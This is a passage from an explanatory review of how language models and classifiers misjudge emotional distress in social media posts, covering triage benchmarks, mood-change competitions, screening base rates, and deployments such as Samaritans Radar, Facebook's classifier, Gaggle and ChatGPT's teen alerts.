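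### Telling a model where a post came from

If missing context causes models to misjudge posts, supplying that context should help. Aquilina and colleagues told the open-weight models which forum a post came from and asked them to judge it as a member would. In another version of the prompt, they added example posts with the insiders' labels.

With the examples, macro F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.59 for the standard instruction-following version of Ministral 3 and from 0.48 to 0.55 for that of Olmo 3, but Qwen3 hardly improved. Overestimation fell in all six communities, while underestimation rose. The total error rate fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in five communities. It rose only on the men's forum, where the share of posts graded too high fell from 27% to 24% but the share graded too low rose from 12% to 18%. On the women's forum, underestimation rose from 8% to 17%.

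One veteran's post shows how this can go wrong. The writer felt like a fraud for receiving a full disability rating without having seen combat, and mentioned unpleasant thoughts about self-harm. Insiders graded the post Mild. Qwen3 graded it Moderate+ from the post alone. When also given the examples, it compared the post to a routine question about benefits and graded it None. Both answers are one grade away from the insiders' label, so they would be scored as equally wrong. But the criteria put any thought of self-harm under Moderate+, so Qwen3's original answer looks more accurate than the insiders' label.

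The larger commercial models did not receive these prompts. A prompt that lowers severity grades might help Gemini, but it could make Claude Opus 4 miss even more distress.

### Comparisons with clinicians

Models' ratings also tended to be too high in research that compared them with clinicians' ratings. Settanni, Quilghini and Marengo (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy and consistency of large language models*, asked three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, how urgently the people who wrote 425 Italian Reddit posts needed help. Trained clinicians rated the same posts on an adapted psychiatric triage scale. All three models consistently overestimated urgency, yet their ratings had moderate to strong correlations with the clinicians'. Both can be true because a model that rated every post one level too high would still rank the posts in the right order. Claude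 3.5 Sonnet caught most of the urgent posts but also produced many false positives, whereas the later Claude Opus 4 erred in the opposite direction on the American posts. This difference may be due to the models themselves or to whether they were asked about urgency or severity.

In the CLPsych 2024 competition, programs received experts' ratings of suicide risk for 125 Reddit users and had to find or summarise the evidence for those ratings (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task*). The competition therefore did not test grading, although it sometimes appears alongside studies that do. The programs found a similar share of the relevant evidence at every risk level, but at lower levels they picked out more text that the experts had not. Chim and colleagues suggest that the signs of lower risk are subtler. Programs asked for evidence may also return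 something even when there is little to find. Only 13 of the users were at low risk, so the pattern is uncertain.

Newer chatbots still overestimate urgency. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 invented cases, with 28 at each of four levels of urgency. The chatbots made 786 errors, of which 763 were too urgent. Because every level was equally common, the limits of the scale cannot explain such a lopsided result. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies. These are the percentages of cases that three of the newest models placed at the intended level:

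| Chatbot | Routine care | Within a week | Within 24–48 hours | Immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 7% | 25% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 29% | 54% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 46% | 36% | 96% |

Averaged over all 15 chatbots, accuracy on the "within a week" cases was 19.6%, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

The chatbots mostly ranked the cases in the right order but set the boundaries between urgency levels too low. Weilnhammer and colleagues set a fixed rule for converting each chatbot's answers, such as counting "within 24–48 hours" as "within a week". The rules raised average accuracy from 51.4% to 68.2% without causing any chatbot to miss more emergencies. The test used new wordings of the same cases, so it is unclear how well the rules would work on new cases.

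Some of the chatbots' apparent errors may come from the urgency levels that the cases were meant to represent. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases to fit levels chosen in advance, and 50 clinicians then rated them independently. On the cases where the clinicians largely agreed, 36.1% of the chatbots' answers were more urgent than the intended level, but only 23.1% were more urgent than the clinicians' ratings. Two clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63.1% of the time, and a clinician and a chatbot agreed 58.2% of the time.

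Seven of the 23 missed emergencies involved the same case, a person with severe panic who had hardly eaten or slept for days and could not stay safe alone. The chatbots that missed it gave reasons such as the lack of a suicide plan or psychosis. A loaded phrase can raise a grade, and if these explanations are accurate, the absence of a well-known warning sign can lower one too far.

The cases were also much easier to read than most posts, because each message included every relevant fact and was typically over 500 words long. Krishnan and colleagues tested language models and commercial moderation programs on real SuicideWatch posts that a psychiatrist had graded. Claude Haiku 4.5, with clinical criteria in its prompt, reached a macro F1 of 0.562. The best commercial program reached 0.395, mainly because such programs assigned too many posts to the most severe level, a suicide attempt. Model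 size made little difference, with GPT-4o at 0.509 and the smaller GPT-4o mini at 0.489.

### Community judgment or clinical assessment?

Whether a model grades distress too high depends on whose grades count as correct. Grades from members of the author's community are a sensible standard for predicting how a post will strike its intended readers. Using them may also protect authors from being treated as ill because of experiences that are ordinary in their community, such as a non-binary person's doubts about identity labels.

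The insiders' label has a serious weakness as a guide to who needs help, because a problem can be both common and severe. The veteran who dreads fireworks may need treatment even if many others feel the same. A clinical assessment is meant to detect that need and considers symptoms and risks that other readers may overlook. But clinicians who see only a post lack the same information as everyone else, and those who don't know the community may misread the post as outsiders do.

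Both standards are weaker than their names suggest. Only 35% of the insiders used the forum even occasionally, and all were paid raters. Only one of the 50 clinicians who rated the triage cases is recorded as being a psychiatrist, although the specialty of most is unknown. A stronger study would have clinicians interview people soon after they post and compare the results with insiders' and outsiders' grades.

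Even then, the right standard would depend on what the grade is for. One veteran wrote about a past suicide attempt and added that regular medication had since kept them stable enough to return to work. Insiders graded the post None, and outsiders graded it Moderate+. None is reasonable if the grade is meant to measure the veteran's current distress. But an earlier attempt is one of the risk factors that Chim and colleagues listed for their competition, so a clinician assessing suicide risk would have reason to take the post more seriously than the insiders did.

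## Emotions that change within a post or over weeks

The veteran who wrote about a past suicide attempt and a stable present described two states in one post, but the post could receive only one grade. The same problem arises when a post mixes relief with dread, or when a person's mood changes from one post to the next. A classifier can interpret every sentence correctly and still lose these differences when it reduces the results to one label or average.

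### Opposed feelings in one post

Here is an invented post that ends on a cheerful line:

"Work has been horrible. I've slept three hours a night. My sister rings every evening. Great film on later, so I'm off to the sofa."

VADER finds two emotional words in the post, "horrible" (−2.5) and "great" (3.1). They add up to 0.6, which VADER converts to a score of 0.15, so the post counts as positive. Without the last sentence, which praises a film, the description of a miserable week would score −0.54.

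A classifier that can assign several labels might choose both sadness and joy. This is better than either label alone, but a post about a wonderful week that ended with a sad film could get the same two labels. Models may also assign too many labels. Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, used Gemma 3 27B, an LLM from 2025, to identify psychological elements such as anxiety or self-criticism in Reddit posts. In one run it reported 555, while the annotators had marked 292.

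Scoring each sentence separately preserves the change of tone. VADER gives the four sentences −0.54, 0, 0 and +0.62. The second gets 0 because it has no emotional word, although three hours' sleep a night may be the most worrying fact in the post. An LLM would probably detect that, but it could still misclassify a sentence taken out of context. For example, the sister's calls could be a comfort, a nuisance or a sign that the sister is worried. If the program then averages the four scores, it gets 0.02, about the same as for a neutral post.

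In *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026*, Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina (2026) trained two transformers, BERT and ModernBERT, to assign each sentence to one of 32 psychological categories or to none. Both had a macro F1 of about 0.8 on single sentences, but when the researchers combined the sentence labels for whole posts, the score was 0.274. Most sentences in a post were irrelevant, but the classifier put too many of them into a category, and these errors accumulated. The 0.8 was probably too high anyway, because an LLM had written many of the example sentences.

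Another method scores each target, meaning each thing the writer has a feeling about. Work would be negative and the film positive. This suits a restaurant review that praises the food and criticises the service. It works less well when the writer names no target, as in the sentence about sleep, where the writer's own state matters most.

As with "lol" after a complaint, none of these methods can determine whether the cheerful ending is sincere.

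*Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that treated mixed posts as normal. Annotators looked for "self-states", which are feelings, behaviour, thoughts and wishes that tend to occur together. A self-state is adaptive if it helps someone meet needs such as closeness to others, and maladaptive if it gets in the way. A post can contain both kinds. The distinction differs from the one between positive and negative emotion, since grief and justified anger count as adaptive and mania counts as maladaptive.

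The competing programs had to pick out the passages that showed maladaptive and adaptive states. The best recall, measured here by how closely the programs' selections matched the annotators' passages in meaning, was 0.71 for maladaptive passages and 0.59 for adaptive ones. Tseriotou and colleagues suggest that positive experiences are subtler and harder for current LLMs to identify. An LLM might therefore make the opposite mistake to VADER's on the invented post, detecting the lost sleep but missing the sister's support.

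### What an average hides

Averages over time lose information even if every score is right. Suppose that a perfect classifier scores four people's moods each day from −3 to +3:

| Week | Daily scores | Mean | Variability | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falling | +3, +3, +3, 0, −3, −3, −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Rising | −3, −3, −3, 0, +3, +3, +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
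| Swinging | +3, −3, +3, −3, +3, −3, 0 | 0 | 3 | 31.5 |

The four weeks have the same mean. Variability is the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean. It separates the flat week from the other three but ignores the order of the days. Instability is the average squared change from one score to the next. For the falling week, it is (0 + 0 + 9 + 9 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 3. Instability distinguishes the swinging week but is the same for someone getting steadily worse and someone getting steadily better. A program has to keep the direction of the change to tell those two apart.

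### Switches and escalations

*Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (2022) proposed looking for the points in a series of posts where the author's mood changes, and introduced a dataset of 500 people's posts. *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task* (Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition based on this idea, with two kinds of change. A switch is a sudden shift from positive to negative mood, or the reverse, as when someone is delighted with a new job on Monday and dreads it on Tuesday. An escalation is a gradual progression to a very negative or very positive mood, as when someone is tired on Monday, fed up on Wednesday and hopeless on Friday.

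In practice, the two can be hard to separate. *Creation and evaluation of timelines for longitudinal user posts* (2023) describes an annotated example in which an escalation starts at its most intense post and then eases, which does not seem gradual. Under the LLM instructions in *LiFT* (2026), a new topic is not in itself a change of mood, and stronger wording counts as escalation only if the severity increases.

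The 2022 data came from Reddit and consisted of 256 timelines, each a series of posts by one person, usually covering about two months. The timelines contained about 6,200 posts by 186 people. Four annotators read each timeline in order. They marked where a switch began and how long the new mood lasted, and for an escalation they marked the peak and the posts leading to or from it. All other posts counted as no change. The labels do not record whether a person was getting better or worse, so even a program that predicted them perfectly would not reveal this.

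The annotators often disagreed about switches and escalations. At least three of the four agreed on only 26% of the posts that any of them assigned to a switch, compared with 31% for escalations and 83% for no change. Ties went to the rarer label, so a post could count as part of a switch when only two annotators thought it was.

These are the F1 scores for some of the systems, all of them older than today's LLMs:

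| System | Switch | Escalation | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, each post alone | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| BERT trained on another platform | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| IIITH | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| WResearch | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| UoS (highest average) | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Switches are harder to detect than escalations, as the first row shows. A program that judged each post alone found about half of the escalation posts, presumably because very strong feeling is often visible in a single post. It found only about 2 of the 83 switch posts, since a switch depends on what came before. The two leading teams, UoS and WResearch, both used the sequence of posts, but UoS still found only about 25 of the switch posts and raised roughly as many false alerts. IIITH found 52% of the switch posts, but about four in five of its alerts were wrong.

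The classifiers could perform worse on ordinary users, because Tsakalidis and colleagues selected timelines that suited the task. For the newly collected data, they considered only periods in which 17% to 82% of a person's posts were in mental health forums. About 28% of the test posts were part of a switch or an escalation, probably a far higher share than among a random person's posts.

### From mood to well-being

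In the 2025 competition, programs also rated each author's well-being from 1 to 10, based on how well they were functioning socially, at work and psychologically. The programs had only 30 timelines for training and 10 for testing. The best program, a weighted combination of LLMs, had a mean squared error of 1.92, so it was typically off by about 1.4 points. Always answering 7 gave an error of about 2.7 points.

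Well-being and mood can change separately. Someone can have a terrible evening without functioning any worse, or gradually stop coping while sounding much the same. Tseriotou and colleagues compared the new scores with the 2022 labels for the same posts and found a correlation of 0.44 between the size of a change in well-being and the presence of a switch or escalation.

Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task*, describe a successor that combined self-states with switches and escalations. According to Buyanov and colleagues, a switch now meant a difference of more than 2 points in well-being between consecutive posts. These are the main results for detecting changes, averaged over the scores for posts and for timelines:

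| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 0.27 |
| Changes calculated from predicted well-being | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned on pairs of posts | 0.55 |
| TempoFormer, a transformer that uses the time between posts | 0.57 |
| Traditional classifiers using LLMs' ratings of self-states | 0.57 |
| Best team | 0.60 |

In *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the Qwen model and found that a version twice as large scored lower. They attribute this to the small training set of about 500 examples, which also discouraged them from showing the model more than two posts at once. A longer series of posts should in principle help with escalations, but a model trained on so few timelines can easily memorise their accidental details.

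UoS's 2022 average of 0.65, which is higher than the 2026 scores, included the easy "no change" label. Without that label, it would have been 0.52. The best team in 2026 got 0.64 when scored on posts, which suggests progress if that figure covers only switches and escalations. The comparison is rough because the definition of a switch had changed and the new test set covered only ten people.

Switches remained harder to detect than escalations. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues, who built the traditional classifiers, raised their F1 for escalation posts from 0.59 to 0.71, partly by including posts written afterwards in the program's input. This is reasonable for studying past behaviour, but a program meant to raise timely alerts can't use posts that haven't been written yet.

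### Is unstable emotion a sign of depression?

People with depression tend to report more unstable negative moods in diary studies, so researchers have looked for the same pattern in posts. *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* (Seabrook, 2018) used a phone app to count emotional words in status updates by 29 Facebook users and 49 Twitter users, who also completed a depression questionnaire.

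On Facebook, people whose use of negative words was more unstable had more severe depressive symptoms, with a correlation of 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.69). The link remained after adjusting for their average use of negative words and, separately, for variability. On Twitter, instability had no significant link with depression, but people whose use of negative words varied less tended to be more depressed, with a correlation of about −0.35 between variability and depression. Seabrook suggests that varied negative language on Twitter may be a healthy response to news and politics.

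With samples this small, chance could explain much of the difference between the platforms. The Facebook result also depends on only about 19 updates per user, of which about five contained a negative word. Updates averaged 19 words. One negative word makes up about 5% of an update that long but half of a two-word update like "Awful day", so some of the measured instability could come from the length of the posts.

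How often people posted was an even better guide to depression than their emotional words. More depressed Facebook users tended to leave shorter gaps between updates (correlation −0.61). Neither adjustment for word use rules out the possibility that posting habits partly explain the instability result.

In *The dynamics of emotion expression on Twitter and mental health*, Joinson, Davis and Simpson (2024) linked a year of tweets, with consent, to questionnaires from a long-running UK study. They scored the tweets with LIWC, VADER and the transformer RoBERTa, which guards against errors by any one program. Among 230 UK adults, more positive and less negative tweets went with fewer symptoms of anxiety, as did greater variability in positive emotion. They found much less evidence of a link between mental health and variability in negative emotion, or instability in any emotion.

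*Vanishing Boundaries* covers far more people, with over 400,000 texts from more than 1,600 X users, half of whom reported a diagnosis of major depression. It found that emotions had a weaker influence on one another over time in the depressed group. That influence is not the same as instability, so the finding doesn't contradict the Facebook result, but it is another reason not to treat large swings as the typical sign of depression in posts.

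### Gaps, deleted posts and sarcasm

All these measures assume that the posts are a fair sample of someone's moods. In the falling week (+3, +3, +3, 0, −3, −3, −3), small changes to what the program sees can have large effects:

| What happens | Scores the program sees | Mean | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | +3, +3, +3, 0, −3, −3, −3 | 0 | 3 |
| The person posts nothing on days 4 to 6 | +3, +3, +3, −3 | 1.5 | 12 |
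| The person deletes the last three posts | +3, +3, +3, 0 | 2.25 | 3 |
| The program takes sarcasm on day 5 as praise | +3, +3, +3, 0, +3, −3, −3 | 0.86 | 9 |

The gap makes a gradual decline look like a sudden drop. Researchers can reduce this effect, as Seabrook did, by giving changes across short gaps more weight than changes across long ones. But this correction can give too much weight to tweets posted close together. The share of negative words in a post lies between 0 and 1, so uncorrected instability cannot exceed 1, but one Twitter user had a corrected value of 38. Only the extra weight on short gaps can explain a number that large, so a burst of tweets within a few minutes may have determined the result for the whole period.

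Weighting cannot recover deleted posts. People may well be most likely to delete the posts they wrote when they felt worst. If so, a timeline collected later would make a person seem happier than one collected live.

The sarcastic post makes the week look three times as unstable. It also creates a false switch from apparent delight on day 5 to misery on day 6. Rutter (2024) used VADER to measure the level and variability of negative feeling in tweets by 1,853 people who reported a diagnosis of anxiety or depression. Since VADER scores much sarcasm as positive, a habitually sarcastic person could appear to have unusually changeable moods. Averaging over more tweets would not remove this error if the person was sarcastic all year.

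### What a user's history adds, and what it costs

History is most useful when a post reveals little by itself. If someone who writes "I'm fine, just tired" has spent two weeks posting about sleepless nights and cancelled plans, there is more reason for concern than if they have just run a marathon. (Earlier posts can also help a program recognise sarcasm.)

The organisers of the 2025 competition tested whether a user's history helps a model rate their well-being. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM from 2024, rate either one post alone or that post together with recent ones, five in all. Adding history reduced the typical error from 2.2 points to 1.3 on posts by people with serious difficulties, but increased it from 1.8 to 2.7 on posts by people who were functioning well. Overall, the ratings became slightly less accurate. This pattern would be expected if past troubles led the model to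 lower its ratings generally. The model could then rate a person who had recovered as unwell for as long as it was shown their old posts.

Other models may use history better, but the competition did not test the large commercial LLMs because the organisers banned any that would send the posts to an outside company. Reddit posts are public, but one person's collected posts can reveal far more than any single post, including things the author never meant any one audience to know.

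In 2022, the organisers kept the timelines on a secure system that had no internet access and did not let researchers copy text out. Shortly before the deadline, they had technical problems and released the data outside that system to teams that had signed a data agreement.

Seabrook's app gave people more privacy by counting the words in their posts on their own phones, uploading only the totals and deleting its copy of the text. Even so, only 223 of the 1,518 people who downloaded it agreed to share their social media data. The researchers could not read the posts, so they could not check whether a sudden burst of negative words expressed despair or was a joke.

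## What the errors do in mental health screening

An unexplained burst of negative words makes a researcher's correlation less reliable, but in a screening program it may trigger an alert about a particular person to a parent, a school or the police. Screening checks a whole population for something most of its members don't have, so most alerts can be false even if the classifier is fairly accurate.

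### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a program scans the posts of 100,000 people, of whom 1%, or 1,000, are in distress. Its sensitivity (another name for recall) is 80%, so it raises an alert for 800 of them and misses 200. Its specificity, the share of people not in distress whom it correctly does not flag, is 95%, so it also raises false alerts for 5% of the other 99,000 people, or 4,950. Only 800 of the 5,750 alerts, about 14%, are correct.

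For a base rate b, the general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = b × sensitivity / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

Jokes about despair cause false alerts and so lower specificity, while masking lowers sensitivity. If joking reduced specificity to 90% or masking reduced sensitivity to 60%, the results would be:

| | True alerts | False alerts | People missed | Alerts that are right |
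|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 800 | 4,950 | 200 | 14% |
| More joking | 800 | 9,900 | 200 | 7.5% |
| More masking | 600 | 4,950 | 400 | 11% |
| Both | 600 | 9,900 | 400 | 6% |

The people who receive the alerts would soon notice the effect of joking, because it raises the number of alerts from 5,750 to 10,700. They would probably not notice the effect of masking, which doubles the number of people missed but lowers the number of alerts only to 5,550.

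Test results can hide the problem because many test sets contain far more distress than the population does. Half of the Reddit users in Shimgekar and colleagues' study went on to post in a suicide forum. At that base rate, 94% of the alerts from a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be correct.

*Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies and found that about 80% used sampling methods that don't represent the population. About three-quarters used suitable measures for data in which one class is rare. Some of the others relied on accuracy, but in the example above, a program that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate. Only 23% explicitly dealt with negation and similar features of language, so many of the programs may have had trouble with "not happy", let alone sarcasm.

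### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers give each person or post a score and raise an alert if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more people in distress but also produces more false alerts. One classifier might give these results for the same 100,000 people at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | People missed | Alerts that are right |
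|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 99% | 500 | 990 | 500 | 34% |
| Middle | 80% | 95% | 800 | 4,950 | 200 | 14% |
| Low | 95% | 80% | 950 | 19,800 | 50 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 300 more people and adds 3,960 false alerts, about 13 for each extra person found. Lowering it from middle to low finds another 150 people and adds 14,850 false alerts, or 99 for each.

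Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alert leads to. If the program only displays a helpline number, 99 unnecessary messages may be acceptable in order to reach one more person. If it sends the police to someone's home, even 13 unnecessary visits may be too many. A single threshold for both purposes would therefore be a poor choice.

A program that classifies posts by their text alone cannot separate people who write the same thing, whatever its threshold. It must flag everyone who posts "I'm fine, just tired" or none of them.

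### Why errors need not cancel in averages

Governments and researchers also use posts to estimate the mood of a whole town or country. Random errors about individuals tend to cancel in a large sample, because some people will appear happier than they are and others less happy. If most of the errors go in one direction, they will bias the estimate even when the sample is large.

In the original example, the program flags 5.75% of people although only 1% are in distress. Someone who knew its error rates could correct for this:

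estimated rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate) = (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 1%

Suppose a second town has the same rate of distress, but people there joke more about despair and specificity is only 90%. The program flags 10.7% of people there, and the same correction gives (10.7 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 7.6%. The second town therefore appears to have more than seven times as much distress as the first. Scanning more people would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

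*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) found a real error of this kind. It compared more than a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 with 1.73 million Gallup survey answers across 1,208 US counties. Counties whose tweets contained more of LIWC's positive words tended to have lower life satisfaction (correlation −0.21). The correlation was −0.27 for LabMT, a list of about 10,000 words that people had rated for happiness.

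A few very common words were the main source of error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about 25% of the positive words that LIWC counted, and all three were more common in counties with lower well-being. When Jaidka and colleagues removed them, LIWC's correlation with happiness rose from −0.13 to 0.13. Removing 15 words from LabMT raised its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. These corrected correlations are still weak, and the improvement might be smaller on new data, because removing words that already correlate negatively with well-being is almost bound to raise the correlation.

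Jaidka and colleagues suggest that people may use words such as "lol" for flirting, amusement or empathy as well as irony and sarcasm, so irony is only one possible cause of the errors. The misleading positive words were more common in the South and Southeast, and much of their link with low well-being disappeared after adjustment for income and education. Averaging many people's tweets removes much of the difference between individuals but keeps regional habits of word use. Among 2,321 individual Facebook users, the correlation between LIWC's positive words and well-being was close to zero (0.04) rather than negative.

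Methods that learned from labelled sentences or survey answers did better, and their correlations with life satisfaction and happiness were all positive. The best model, trained directly on county surveys, reached 0.51 to 0.64 across measures, though it was tested on the same kind of data it learned from. According to the World Happiness Report (2023), the correlation between Twitter-based estimates and counties' life satisfaction, when checked against a different survey, has risen from 0.37 to 0.54 over about a decade, compared with 0.35 for income alone.

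These trained models may not be measuring mood. Jaidka and colleagues note that words such as "taxes" and "mortgages" count as signs of well-being because prosperous people use them. That helps rank counties but would be little use for detecting a bad month in one of them. None of the methods estimated worry well, and worry is closer to distress than life satisfaction is. All of the methods predate today's LLMs.

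### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, made an early public attempt to screen posts for distress with Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter plug-in. It launched the plug-in on 29 October 2014 and suspended it on 7 November. The plug-in searched for words and phrases including "depressed", "hate myself" and "help me", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. Searching for a phrase like "help me" cannot distinguish posts by people in distress from posts asking for help with moving house.

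People signed up to monitor the accounts they followed. When a tweet matched the list, the subscriber received an email with a link to it and a question about whether they were worried. If they were, the charity's website gave advice on offering support. Nobody at Samaritans looked at the tweet first, so only the subscriber reviewed it, and they might have been a close friend of the author or somebody the author had never met. Digiday (2014) reported that 3,000 subscribers were monitoring more than 1.6 million accounts, an average of over 500 each.

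The only published error figure is that 4% of the alerts were genuine. Digiday attributes it to The Register, a technology news site, but does not explain who decided which alerts were genuine, or how. The figure is believable for a program that matches a list of phrases. In the example of 100,000 people, 4% of alerts would be genuine if the program had 80% sensitivity and about 81% specificity.

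The Register's *Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you* (2014) describes how a reporter set off an alert with a flippant tweet. The reporter warned that people would start to ignore the alert emails if too many were wrong. False positives could then cause false negatives, because a subscriber who had stopped reading the emails would miss the genuine ones.

Many objections concerned consent and possible harm to users more than accuracy. Samaritans did not notify the people being monitored or ask for their consent. Critics feared that bullies could use the alerts to find out when someone was vulnerable. Others worried that people would censor their tweets and lose a place where they had found support. Such self-censorship would also make distress harder for both friends and software to detect.

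The UK's data protection regulator concluded that Samaritans' Radar plug-in risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law. In its letter to Samaritans, reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), the regulator argued that an email from a respected charity adds weight to a tweet. It knew of no complaint showing that anyone had suffered damage and distress while the plug-in was running. Samaritans intended Radar to give friends a second chance to see a worrying tweet, but its own account includes no figure for how many people the plug-in helped. The charity apologised, closed Radar permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

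### Facebook's classifier

Facebook also began with a list of phrases, which flagged jokes. Card (2018) explains in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that students' complaints about having so much homework they wanted to kill themselves produced too many false positives for the human reviewers. The company had few genuine examples to train a classifier on, and nearly all other Facebook posts were too different from them to help it much with difficult cases.

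The solution was to use posts that other users had reported as possibly suicidal but trained reviewers had judged not to show a person at risk. These included many of the homework jokes, so the classifier could learn to tell a joke about suicide from a serious statement instead of just recognising the subject.

Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) describes a system in which one set of models scored the text of a post and another scored the comments below it. A further model combined these scores with details such as the time of day and the day of the week. Comments such as "Are you OK?" were a strong sign that friends were taking the post seriously. Comments asking where the person was tended to appear when the danger was immediate. Posts with a high enough score went to reviewers, who could show the author sources of support or, in serious cases, contact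 the local authorities.

Comments add information that the post lacks, but only when someone notices that something is wrong. A user who convinces friends that all is well will not receive worried comments, and neither will someone with no friends on the site. The training labels have a similar gap. They came from posts that users had reported and reviewers had assessed, so they could not include examples of distress that nobody had noticed.

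Facebook reported that by September 2018 it had worked with first responders on more than 1,000 wellness checks, which are visits to see whether a person is safe, after alerts from its detection system. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) states that reports its software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017) quotes a Facebook product manager as saying that the AI was more accurate than reports from users.

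None of these accounts gives a precision or recall figure. The figure of 1,000 checks doesn't show how many of the people visited were in danger, how many alerts the reviewers rejected or how many people the system missed, though the checks could have saved many lives. In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), a company representative argued that publishing too much detail could help people to "play games with the system". That might justify keeping the trigger phrases secret, but it is a weak reason for withholding error rates.

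A critic interviewed in the same report feared that people who expected a police visit would stop talking openly about suicide. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), a law review article, lists other possible harms, including needless confinement, violent confrontations with police and an increased risk of suicide. These concerns are reasons to find out what happened after each wellness check, but they aren't evidence that Facebook's checks caused such harm.

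### Monitoring software in schools

Thousands of US school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might harm themselves or others. Alerts can go to school officials and the police. The companies do not disclose their false alarm rates, according to the Associated Press article *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), so outsiders can learn them only where schools keep records.

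Records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, show that Gaggle's software flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of these to be non-issues, and over 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Students from a photography class were sent to the principal's office because it wrongly flagged their pictures as nudity.

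Just over a third of the alerts were therefore right by the officials' standard, which is much better than the 14% in the invented example. But that share covers violence, nudity and other problems as well as distress, so it does not show how well Gaggle detects distress. It also depends on the judgement of the officials, who may have dismissed a student who passed off a serious message as a joke. The officials also had no way to count the distressed students who never triggered an alert.

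Some communities set off far more alerts than others. According to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, Gaggle issued alerts about roughly 10% of students in Vancouver, Washington, between October 2023 and October 2024, and about one in four at the district's arts school. Officials called one student there to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts students may also differ from others in ways unrelated to their fiction, but a program that attributes a character's feelings to the author will raise more false alarms where people write more stories.

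These errors can have severe consequences. In August 2023, classmates of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle was monitoring the chat, and officers arrested her that morning. Her family says the officers questioned and strip-searched her, and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then placed her under house arrest for eight weeks, required her to have a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

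Her mother called the joke wrong and stupid but said the context showed it was no threat. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the software, which was meant to help adults step in before a problem reached the police. A new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to law enforcement. The software flagged the joke, but adults decided how to respond, so a more accurate program would have solved only part of the problem.

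Alerts about self-harm can also lead to students being hospitalised against their will. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in great danger, but the figure alone does not show how many. A lawyer from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

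Schools also report benefits. Lawrence officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and other educators say it has saved lives. A counsellor in Vancouver even saw some value in false alarms, because they gave her a reason to meet students she did not know. That seems reasonable when an alert leads to a friendly conversation, but not when it leads to what happened to the girl in Tennessee.

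The alerts also create a privacy risk. They include screenshots of what students wrote, and for the first 72 hours anyone with the link can open them without logging in. Newsday reports Gaggle's explanation that this lets school staff, who often receive alerts on their phones late at night, respond quickly.

### Alerts from chatbots

Chatbot companies have begun sending alerts about private conversations. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, which notify parents in what it calls "limited high-risk situations". In August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and extended the notifications to eating disorders.

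In mental health screening, testers mostly found missed cases. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, describes tests in which adults posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent received an alert. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) adds that one tester talked about self-harm for 15 minutes and that other conversations lasted up to an hour. Masking cannot explain these failures, because the testers stated the danger openly.

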